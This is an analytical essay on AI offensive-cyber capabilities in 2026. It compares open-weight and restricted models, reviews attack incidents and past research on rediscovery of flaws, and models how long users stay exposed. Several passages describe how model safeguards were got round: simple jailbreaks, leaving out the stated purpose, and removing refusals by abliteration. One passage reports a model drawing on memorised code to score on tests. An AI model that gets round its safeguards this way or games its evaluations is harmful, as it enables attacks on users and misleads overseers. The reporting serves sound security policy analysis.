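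In October Anthropic (2026) wrote of Glasswing that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk." Outsiders can't tell how large the reduction was, because they would need to compare software whose owners had Mythos with similar software whose owners didn't, and the partners hold most of the data.

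## Open-weight models and the attacks of 2026

A restriction stops holding attackers back once they can download another model that does the same work. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its ability to write exploits, and a little under five months later attackers could download a model with that ability. AI-assisted attacks then increased, though most of those that investigators have described used weaknesses defenders already knew about.

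### How quickly open models catch up

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting the months between the two releases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first such estimate in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill such as taking apart a compiled program. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well on these tasks at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February.

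The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. AISI therefore estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

That range makes one of the two models AISI tested look better than it was. On the short tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. On the simulated network, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and wasn't a leading model for hacking even then. An open model can evidently be close behind on single skills and much further behind on a whole attack. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models,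 which a determined attacker would do.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2 by a different method. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) estimates a single skill score for each model from the tasks it solves and how difficult they are, so models don't all have to take the same tests. On this scale, a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400). If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 200 points ahead has about a 76% chance, and one 400 points ahead has about 91%.

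GLM-5.2 scored close to Opus 4.6, so the lag was again about four months. It was still well behind the best models of the time at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, which is built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points in CAISI's evaluation, against 38% for Opus 4.8 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

In July the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it above GLM-5.2, and in one attempt out of ten it took over the whole simulated network. But it failed to exploit any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws to run its own code, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 of them on average. So the open models the institutes had tested still lacked the ability that Anthropic had withheld in April.

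Within weeks GLM-5.3 had the same ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report for Anthropic that the model can build complete exploits by itself. Vonk (2026) relays the scores in *Open weights, no brakes*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On 100 tasks drawn from projects in Google's fuzzing service, GLM-5.3 took full control 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and had a restriction to justify, but Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 support this finding.

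Epoch AI itself estimates a longer lag. Barry finds that GLM-5.3's score on an index of hacking benchmarks matches that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January at only four months.

| Test | Open model | Closed level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
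| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined score | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 (August) | best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Anthropic, exploit writing | GLM-5.3 (August) | nearly Mythos Preview (April) | 4 to 5 months |

Part of the disagreement may come from how closed models improved this year. Mythos Preview was so much better than earlier models that an open model slightly short of it gets matched with a closed model from February. The measured lag then grows from four months to six, although the open model may be nearly as useful to an attacker. The lag also depends on the task, so a lag in writing exploits for a known flaw is weak evidence of the lag in breaking into a company from start to finish.

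Tests of whole attacks suggest a longer lag. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an evaluation in which the security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen attacks, each with several stages that depend on one another. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months.

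Irregular also found a reason to distrust some scores. It planted flaws in well-known open source code and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on a remembered copy of the code. Comparing the two versions can reveal a planted change, but it wouldn't reveal the image library's overflow, because the remembered copy would contain the same mistake. Closed models also draw on remembered code, so this probably inflates absolute scores more than it distorts comparisons between models.

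None of these figures shows how long the next restriction will last. AISI says its results don't show whether open models will match the jumps of April as quickly as they matched earlier ones. The leading closed models have also improved, and the catch-up period starts again with each new one. In December the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), whose title refers to the newest of these closed models.

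An attacker can also make up for an open model's weakness by running it many times. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make more than forty attempts with the open model for the price of a single attempt with the closed model.

### What the open developers held back

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had trained the model on hacking exercises specifically to improve these skills. During the delay, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled conditions, while Z.ai tested its safeguards. Z.ai then released all 320 billion parameters under a license that lets anyone use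 and change them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Z.ai's two-week delay is a third of the time the image library's maintainers need to write one fix. It may not have hurt Z.ai much either, since a short wait before releasing a model's weights has become normal, whatever the reason for it. Moonshot had planned to release Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model, and it held back those of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, for about two weeks. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), co-host Florian Brand says developers increasingly give themselves a few weeks of exclusive access before releasing the weights.

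GLM-5.3's safeguards also did little to prevent misuse. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring run on the host's computers, so people who download the model and run it themselves avoid both. The effects of the training remain in the downloaded weights, but Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, and the model refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios.

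CAISI's tests of the earlier GLM-5.2 show that attackers can get around such training by not stating their purpose. The model refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but none of 10 exploit-writing tasks that stated no purpose.

An attacker can also remove a model's refusals altogether by altering its weights, a technique called *abliteration*. Vonk puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200, and some companies already sell online access to abliterated models.

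In October, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. This is harder to undo than a refusal, because an attacker would have to train the model on the missing material. The Next Web reported that the filter cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while the previous model had scored 33%. The filter therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, presumably because much of the skill comes from general ability with code. Based on early benchmark results, Ament and colleagues thought Kimi K3.1 Pro might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at attacks like theirs on Firefox.

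### The same models in maintainers' hands

Defenders such as Hugging Face and Anil Madhavapeddy have also used these models after American companies turned them away. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an answer to Mythos, arguing that open source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too.

The image library's maintainers wouldn't have to send anyone a passport photo to use an open-weight model, and nobody could take the model back once they had a copy. But they would probably have to rent a computer to run it, because at one byte per parameter, the precision at which CAISI ran GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 needs around 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than a volunteer's laptop has.

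Z.ai also offers to scan maintainers' public code. By its own count, published the day it launched the product, its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical, including some in the Linux kernel. But an extra scanning service doesn't help a project like curl, which already gets more reports than its maintainers can read.

### What attackers did

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that soon after the open model GLM-5.2 came out in June, criminals on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could talk it into hacking tasks. Some told it that they wanted to protect their company. But Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint said that many of the AI-written exploits and malware researchers had found in real use were not very good, because few criminals had the skill to use AI at scale.

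The autumn's incidents are harder to interpret. Their relevance to the dispute over restriction depends on whether anyone has shown that AI played a part, whether the flaws were new, and whether the attackers got in through open source software.

| Event | Was AI shown to be used? | Was the flaw new? | Was open source the way in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit that Google caught, May | Yes, by the attackers | Yes | Yes, with a valid password |
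| Rise in UK attacks since September | Yes, by the attackers | No | Unclear |
| Japan's breach reports, October | Suspected in many | Unclear | Unclear |
| PHP flaws of "Black October" | Yes, by the researchers who found them | Yes, until the fix | Yes |
| FBI warning, December | Yes, by the attackers | Unclear | Unclear |
| Two exploited flaws credited to Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

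In May, Google's threat intelligence group described the first zero-day exploit that it was confident somebody had developed with AI. According to Unmitigated Risk's *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part*, the exploit was a short program that bypassed two-factor authentication on an open source tool for managing computers over the web. The attacker already needed a working username and password. A criminal group planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google told the tool's maker and disrupted the campaign.

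Google attributed the code to AI because of its style, which included help menus, tutorial-like explanatory notes, and a severity score that the model had made up. This is good evidence that a model wrote the program, but it doesn't prove that a model found the flaw. A model could have found it, though. The login system trusted something it should have checked, and fuzzers tend to miss that kind of error.

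This is the clearest known case of an attacker using an AI-written exploit for a new flaw in open source software, which is what supporters of restriction feared. It happened in the spring, before GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 existed, so the models attackers could already get were enough to write the exploit.

**Britain.** *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen this rise since September. Attackers take AI agent software built for authorized testing and run it on cheap open models, or on commercial models using access bought from illegal resellers. One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission. But the agency says that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel."

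Restricting the discovery of new flaws could have done little about attacks like these. Limiting exploit writing might have slowed some of them, though many intrusions need no new exploit. The resellers also let criminals get around a company's identity checks, even when the model never leaves the company's computers.

Three weeks before that warning, the NCSC had sounded calmer about the present. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), officials say vendors are fixing a surge of vulnerabilities, but experts have not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements could both be true if attackers are launching more AI-assisted attacks but leaving most of the newly discovered flaws alone.

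Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the rate had risen about eightfold. Many of the breaches are suspected to involve AI, but this has not been confirmed. Breach reports are an imperfect measure of attacks, since one break-in at a shared supplier can require hundreds of its customers to file reports.

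On December 5, Newsweek reported an FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. The timing matches the British account. Showing whether open source played a part in the campaigns would require details of the entry points.

In an earlier case, an attacker used open source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, as researchers at the security company Dream found in August.

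**Black October** refers to disclosures of vulnerabilities, not a wave of attacks. Lambert mentions one in the code-hosting software GitLab and one called PHP2Shell, which is almost certainly the set of PHP flaws that Wiz Research found with AI models. Anyone who studied PHP's October 21 fix could attack sites that hadn't installed it. Soon afterward John Hultquist, a senior analyst at Google, posted an update that Lambert's podcast notes summarize as "hasn't caused a disaster yet."

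In the largest theft of that month, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to Futurism's account of the company's investigation, they prepared for months, using sham job interviews and a hijacked AI tool. The theft probably did not rely on a flaw in open source code. Lambert points out that cryptocurrency firms lost large sums to hackers long before anyone had an AI model that could help.

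**Flaws credited to Anthropic.** By November, VulnCheck had found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic, CVE-2026-61500 and CVE-2026-26980. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity takes this as a sign that the flaws aren't much use to attackers and that the talk of danger was overblown. But a low number is what Anthropic hoped for, since it wanted the flaws fixed before anyone could use them. The count also covers only flaws that defenders found, so it would miss any that an attacker discovered with a strong model and kept secret.

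The count would be more informative if we also knew the share of comparable human-found flaws that attackers exploited over the same months, and whether the two attacks came before or after the fixes. If they came after, they would be further examples of attackers working from published fixes.

The whole record also leans toward known flaws because investigators can recognize attacks that use them fairly easily, while a good zero-day attack may go unnoticed for months. The scarcity of AI-built zero-days in public reports is evidence that they are rare, but the reports probably undercount them.

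### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

In early October, a little over a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert argued that the alarm over Mythos had been mistaken. GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. If Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, he wrote, "the world would have been more or less fine." He expected more incidents but called the result an acceleration rather than a step change in risk. He also said the coming months could refute his opponents' prediction.

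After the disclosures of late October, some critics said that nobody serious had predicted a true disaster. But Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, had said in April that if Anthropic's Mythos model reached criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had written that attackers with Mythos would have "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits" against nearly every program in use, and that the result would be chaos. Anthropic had been more careful, saying that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and that the consequences "could be severe."

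On October 30 Lambert said he largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had described a period of instability without predicting collapse. He still argued that harm requires several steps. For example, someone who can break Firefox still has to get victims to visit a malicious page. He thinks people are good at muddling through this sort of trouble.

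Anthropic correctly forecast that the ability would spread quickly, and by its own figures this took less than five months. The disaster Wiblin described has not happened in the three months since GLM-5.3 became available to download. Mowshowitz was half right, because defenders' counts show that the flaws existed in enormous numbers, but attackers have not visibly made much use of them. The chaos he described has mostly affected maintainers and the companies that run large online services.

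Lambert's "acceleration" describes the autumn better than any of these. His evidence was thin when he wrote, because a month is very little time for criminals to learn a new tool. Britain's NCSC later dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September, before he published. It's also hard to say how much GLM-5.3 contributed, because the NCSC blames cheap open models in general, and several were already available.

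The record can't settle Lambert's claim about April, though. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, the owners of the most widely used software had spent almost five months searching it with Mythos and fixing the flaws they found. If Mythos had been released openly in April, those flaws would still have been there. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are therefore equally consistent with the restriction having worked and with it never having been needed. For the same reason, Lambert's opponents can't treat the absence of a disaster as proof that the restriction prevented one.

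Researchers could help separate the two explanations by running GLM-5.3 on the versions of Firefox, Linux and other major programs in use in April. They could then count the working attacks it builds from flaws that defenders have since fixed. A large number would mean that the months of repairs had removed real danger. Nobody appears to have published such a test, although anyone with the old versions, the downloaded model and enough money could run one.

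On November 3, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in the number of cyber incidents in Britain over the coming months.

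## When restriction lowers risk and when it raises it

The evidence from 2026 is not enough to tell whether withholding Mythos helped, but a calculation can show what the answer depends on. The calculation starts from an older dispute over how often attackers find the same flaws as defenders.

### Does finding a flaw first take it from an attacker?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla questioned whether defenders help users by finding flaws, because a published fix also reveals the flaw to attackers. Supporters and critics of restriction both assume that finding flaws helps users.

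Suppose an honest researcher is the first person to find the overflow in the image library. If she reports it, the maintainers publish a fix, attackers learn of the flaw from the fix, and some of them attack users who haven't updated. Call the cost of those public attacks *P*. If she keeps quiet, there may never be any attacks, because nobody else may ever find the flaw. But with some probability *r* an attacker does find it. He uses it secretly for a while, at a cost of *S*, until somebody notices, and the public attacks follow anyway. Reporting therefore lowers the expected cost only if

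*r* × (*S* + *P*) > *P*

If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, *r* has to be above 80%. Rescorla expected secret attacks to do less damage, because an attacker who uses a flaw widely soon reveals it, while many users take months to install a fix.

Rescorla then tried to estimate *r*. If searching used up a program's flaws, people should find fewer of them as the program ages. He looked for that decline in a US government database and found no clear sign of it in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris, FreeBSD or Red Hat Linux. Even under assumptions he chose to favor disclosure, half the flaws would still be undiscovered after about two and a half years. If the supply of flaws is practically endless, two people will seldom find the same one, and *r* is close to zero.

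Rescorla also said that automatic updates would make public attacks less harmful and reporting flaws more attractive, while anything that helped attackers work faster from a published fix would have the opposite effect. Since then, browsers have started updating themselves, and AI models have become able to write exploits from fixes within hours. Rescorla added that makers of closed software might be able to fix a flaw without revealing it, but that open source projects generally can't.

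On a mailing list that June, Thor Lancelot Simon rejected the premise that other people were unlikely to find the bugs he found: "a lot of experience tells me very much the opposite." Rescorla replied that the question was open and hadn't received enough study.

### How often two people find the same flaw

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) used Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 to estimate how often people independently find the same flaw. Of 182 flaws with a credited finder, 14 (7.7%) were credited to at least two people who had worked independently. The true share was probably higher, because Microsoft may not have credited everyone, and a second finder could be credited only if they reported the flaw before the patch came out, usually within three months. If 7.7% of flaws gained a second finder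 every three months, more than a quarter would have one within a year.

Ozment also challenged the idea that flaws are practically endless. He traced 39 flaws in an old release of the operating system OpenBSD back to the code that introduced them. Two statistical models that fit the data implied that the supply was running out, with about 4 flaws left by one estimate and 11 by the other. A larger follow-up study also found a decline, but a slower one.

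In the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits from a company that develops them for private customers. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in such a stockpile within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) gave a higher estimate in *Taking Stock*, using more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, most of them from software makers' public records.

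| Study | What it counted | Share found more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Flaws reported to Microsoft, 2002–2004 | 7.7% before the patch |
| Ablon and Bogart | A private company's exploits, 2002–2016 | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.7% in a year, 40% in 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | All the vulnerabilities in their data | 12.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android, 2016–2017 | 21.9% |

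The RAND figure may be too low even by RAND's own data. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit stays secret for 6.9 years on average, assuming a constant risk of discovery. At that rate, outsiders should find about 13% of the exploits in a year, close to Herr and colleagues' overall figure. The two RAND numbers differ partly because the yearly figure is a median across separate years. It also seems to include exploits whose status the researchers couldn't establish, which they left out of the lifespan estimate.

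Hanno Böck, the journalist who had reproduced Heartbleed with AFL, thought the RAND study's data was too weak to support its conclusions. The data came from a single unnamed company with an interest in the result. Ablon and Bogart wanted to know how often rival governments hold the same flaws, but could only count how often the public found the company's flaws. They acknowledged that it was a weak assumption to treat the two as similar. The other studies have a related weakness, since attackers don't report what they find. None of the three studies measured how often an attacker finds a flaw that a defender has found.

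The higher estimates drew criticism too. Herr and colleagues first published a range of 15–20% a year, according to CyberScoop. CyberSecPolitics (2017), a security blog, concluded from their data that the Chrome reports came from fuzzers, "which naturally collide a lot." Often a single fuzzer had hit the same bug repeatedly in slightly different ways. This is a good reason to distrust the figure as a measure of how often human researchers found the same bugs in 2017. It also suggests that the rate should rise when people search with automated tools, as they have in 2026.

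### When everyone runs similar models

Ozment listed similar tools first among the reasons for rediscovery. He also noted that researchers tend to turn to the same kind of target at the same time. Between August and October 2004, researchers published 22 vulnerabilities in graphics libraries, the same kind of software as the image library.

AI has made both effects stronger. In April 2026 the Linux developer Willy Tarreau wrote that the kernel's private security list was receiving five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. He said the list was also receiving duplicate reports of bugs from different people every day, which had never happened before (reproduced in Willison 2026).

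By May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, was complaining of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* also quotes new kernel documentation, which says that several researchers often report the same AI-found bug to the security team on the same day. Tom's Hardware explains that people reporting bugs can't see what others have sent to the private list, so maintainers spend their time sorting duplicates.

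Christopher Robinson, chief security architect at the Open Source Security Foundation, put duplicates at roughly 30% of reported Linux security bugs, according to The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*. At that rate, 100 reports would cover about 70 different bugs, of which at most 30 (43%) had more than one finder. That upper limit is well above the older estimates, but the comparison is loose because some duplicates were of bugs that developers had fixed weeks earlier, and Linux attracts far more attention than most projects do.

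Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026) reports that the kernel's maintainers now generally treat flaws found with AI as public. They ask bug reporters to use the private list only for serious vulnerabilities that attackers could readily exploit.

More rediscovery weakens Rescorla's argument, because an attacker with a similar model would probably have found the flaw anyway. But the Linux figures come from people who mostly share the same public tools, while a restricted model can find flaws that nobody else's tools can. For those flaws, *r* may still be low. If an approved company finds one with Mythos, publishing the fix may reveal it to attackers who would not have found it for months. So Rescorla's argument applies most to the strongest restricted models, and it applies less as attackers' models catch up.

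### Why more searching can help attackers first

According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment tends to help attackers if both sides are spending little and defenders if both are spending a lot. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, which favors attackers while both sides have found few. But a program that doesn't change has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who keeps searching can eventually find nearly all of them.

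Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender have the same chance of finding any one of them. If that chance is 5%, the attacker has a 39% chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender misses. This rises to 94% when each side has a 50% chance of finding a given flaw, then falls to 61% at 90% and 9% at 99%. A new tool that raises each side's chance from 5% to 50% in a neglected library would therefore help attackers, while one that raises it from 90% to 99% in a heavily searched browser would help defenders. Böhme and Falk's fuzzing calculations also suggest that an attacker finds little in code that somebody has already searched with the same tool.

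Murphy and Stone think this kind of reasoning does not apply to most companies, because it assumes that defenders respond to a growing threat. They describe "trailing-edge organizations," which run old software, have few security staff and install updates late. In a UK government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication.

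Companies with weak security have often avoided attack. Murphy and Stone argue that the number of skilled attackers has limited attacks more than any shortage of vulnerable targets, so a company of little interest to attackers could expect to be left alone. AI reduces the work each additional attack takes, which makes such companies worth attacking. Restricting a bug-finding model does little to protect them if attackers can already get in through unpatched flaws.

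### A simple model of exposure

A simple model of a single flaw and one user of the software can combine the speed of discovery with the speed of repair.

- Attackers find the flaw on their own at a rate of *a* per year, and defenders at a rate of *d* per year. A rate of 0.1 means an average wait of ten years, and a rate of 1 means an average wait of one year.
- After a defender finds the flaw, the maintainers take *F* years to publish a fix.
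- The fix then takes *G* years to reach the user.
- The published fix tells attackers everything they need.

The user's *exposure* is the time during which attackers know about the flaw and the user hasn't installed the fix. There are two cases:

1. **Attackers find the flaw first.** This happens with probability *a*/(*a* + *d*). Defenders then need another 1/*d* years on average to find it, and the maintainers need *F* years to fix it. The user is exposed throughout.
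2. **Defenders find the flaw first.** This happens with probability *d*/(*a* + *d*). Attackers may still find the flaw while the maintainers are working on it. On average the user is exposed for *F* − (1 − e^(−*aF*))/*a* years of that work.

In both cases the user is exposed for another *G* years after publication. Adding everything up gives the expected exposure *E*, in years:

*E* = *G* + *F* + *a*/(*d*(*a* + *d*)) − *d*(1 − e^(−*aF*))/(*a*(*a* + *d*))

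The table below sets *G* at 0.05 years (about two and a half weeks) and compares a project that fixes a flaw in 0.2 years (about ten weeks) with one that takes two years. The rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The old rate of 0.1 is near the rate of about 0.14 implied by RAND's lifespan estimate of 6.9 years, but the new rate of 1 is a guess.

| Who has the new tools | *a* | *d* | Exposure with fast fixing (*F* = 0.2) | Exposure with slow fixing (*F* = 2) |
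|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.15 years | 6.14 years |
| Everybody | 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 2.12 |
| Defenders only | 0.1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Attackers only | 1 | 0.1 | 9.32 | 11.06 |

If fixes are fast, giving the new tools to everybody cuts exposure to about an eighth of what it was. Much of the case for openness rests on this comparison. Giving the tools only to defenders cuts exposure by another three quarters, which is the case for restriction. The worst result by far comes from denying maintainers the tools while attackers have an equivalent.

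Real restrictions fall between these extremes because they also slow some defenders. Suppose a restriction cuts the attackers' rate from 1 to 0.1. With fast fixing, it lowers exposure as long as the defenders' rate stays above about 0.37, so they could lose almost two thirds of their speed. If the restriction only halves the attackers' rate, the defenders' rate has to stay above about 0.76. To lower exposure, a restriction that attackers can partly get around, through stolen accounts or open-weight models, therefore has to leave defenders nearly as fast as before.

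The defenders' rate *d* covers everyone who would report the flaw, so a browser company that scans the image library with Mythos can raise it even if the two maintainers have no access.

### What a five-month head start is worth

The table assumes that the rates never change, but in 2026 attackers nearly caught up with Mythos Preview's exploit writing in a little under five months. The same model can handle this if the rates jump from 0.1 to 1 at different times for each side. With fast fixing, the results are:

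| Who has the new tools | Exposure |
|---|---|
| Everybody from the start | 0.66 years |
| Defenders from the start, attackers after five months | 0.48 |
| Nobody for five months, then everybody | 0.67 |
| Nobody for five months, then attackers, with defenders six months behind them | 0.96 |

A five-month head start for defenders lowers exposure by about a quarter if they use it. If they don't, restriction only delays the problem, and exposure stays almost the same. Restriction becomes harmful when defenders get the tool well after attackers do. On these assumptions, its effect depends heavily on when the people who search small projects get approved access. Individual maintainers got the Mythos models only after attackers could download a near equivalent, although Anthropic's partners and its own staff had been scanning open source code since the spring.

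Faster repairs would lower exposure much more than a head start for defenders. For a project that takes two years to fix a flaw, a five-month head start lowers exposure from 2.12 years to 1.79. Cutting the repair time to ten weeks lowers it to 0.66 years, even if attackers get the tools on the first day. Anthropic's disclosure figures suggest many projects are closer to the slow case, since maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them by November.

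### Why the early months are the dangerous ones

An average over a flaw's whole life doesn't show how the risk changes over time. Suppose a program starts with flaws that nobody has found, fixes are instant, and attackers and defenders find each flaw at yearly rates *a* and *d*. After *t* years, the share of flaws that attackers know and defenders don't is (1 − e^(−*at*)) × e^(−*dt*). After six months, that share is about 5% if everybody has the old tools. It is about 24% if everybody has the new tools, because both sides have found many more flaws and attackers found some of them first.

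For nearly two years, attackers hold more flaws at any given moment with the new tools than they would with the old ones. After that they hold fewer, because defenders have found so many of the flaws. This is Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern spread over time. It also explains how Carlini and colleagues can expect defenders to win in the long run and still want to restrict a model in its first months. If the rates in this example were ten times higher, the dangerous period would be ten times shorter, and a head start of a few months for defenders would cover all of it.

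### Users who update late or never

With fast fixing, a user who waits a year to install each fix is exposed for 1.61 years if everybody has the new tools and 1.11 years if only defenders do. Restriction cuts that user's exposure by half a year, or less than a third, compared with three quarters for someone who updates within weeks. For the slow companies that Murphy and Stone describe, the delay in installing updates matters more than who found the flaw.

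The security cameras that contain the image library never receive a fix, so their owners are exposed from the day attackers learn of the flaw. With old tools, attackers learn of it after 5.1 years on average, by which time the owner may have thrown the camera away. If only defenders have the new tools, attackers learn of it after 1.1 years, because the defenders' fix reveals the flaw. If everybody has the new tools, it takes about seven months. Restriction is therefore better for these owners than openness but worse than no new tools, as one would expect from Rescorla's argument.

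### What the model leaves out

In the model, somebody eventually finds every flaw. This assumption makes searching look better than it is, and Rescorla made it in his own calculations to be generous to disclosure. If attackers would never have found a flaw, a defender who finds it exposes users to a period of danger they would otherwise have avoided.

It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent. The Linux duplicates show that they aren't, at least among people with similar tools. If an attacker found every flaw on the same day as a defender, exposure when everybody has the new tools would be *F* + *G*, or 0.25 years instead of 0.66, all of it spent repairing and updating. Flaws also differ in difficulty, and a few that are hard for both sides to find could account for much of the total exposure.

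Damage is left out, so a year in which one government quietly uses a flaw against a few targets counts the same as a year in which every criminal has a working exploit. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) partly addresses this by valuing a report according to how severe the flaw is and the chance that attackers would exploit it before another honest finder reported it. That chance is small for most flaws. According to figures cited by Pesoli and colleagues, Google's analysts counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, while Anthropic's models alone have flagged almost 38,000 candidate flaws this year.

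A published fix does not always give attackers enough to build an exploit. In Anthropic's test, even Mythos Preview failed to exploit more than half of the Firefox fixes. Assuming that every fix immediately leads to an exploit therefore overstates the danger after publication, particularly for users whose attackers have only weaker models.

Finally, developers keep introducing flaws through new code and fixes. If the image library gains two new flaws a year, its users will face on average about ten exposed flaws at any time with the old tools (2 × 5.15) and between one and two with new tools for everybody (2 × 0.66), assuming fast fixing. These averages apply once people have worked through the library's old flaws. If AI also leads developers to write code faster than they can check it, the number of new flaws per year will rise and cancel part of the gain.
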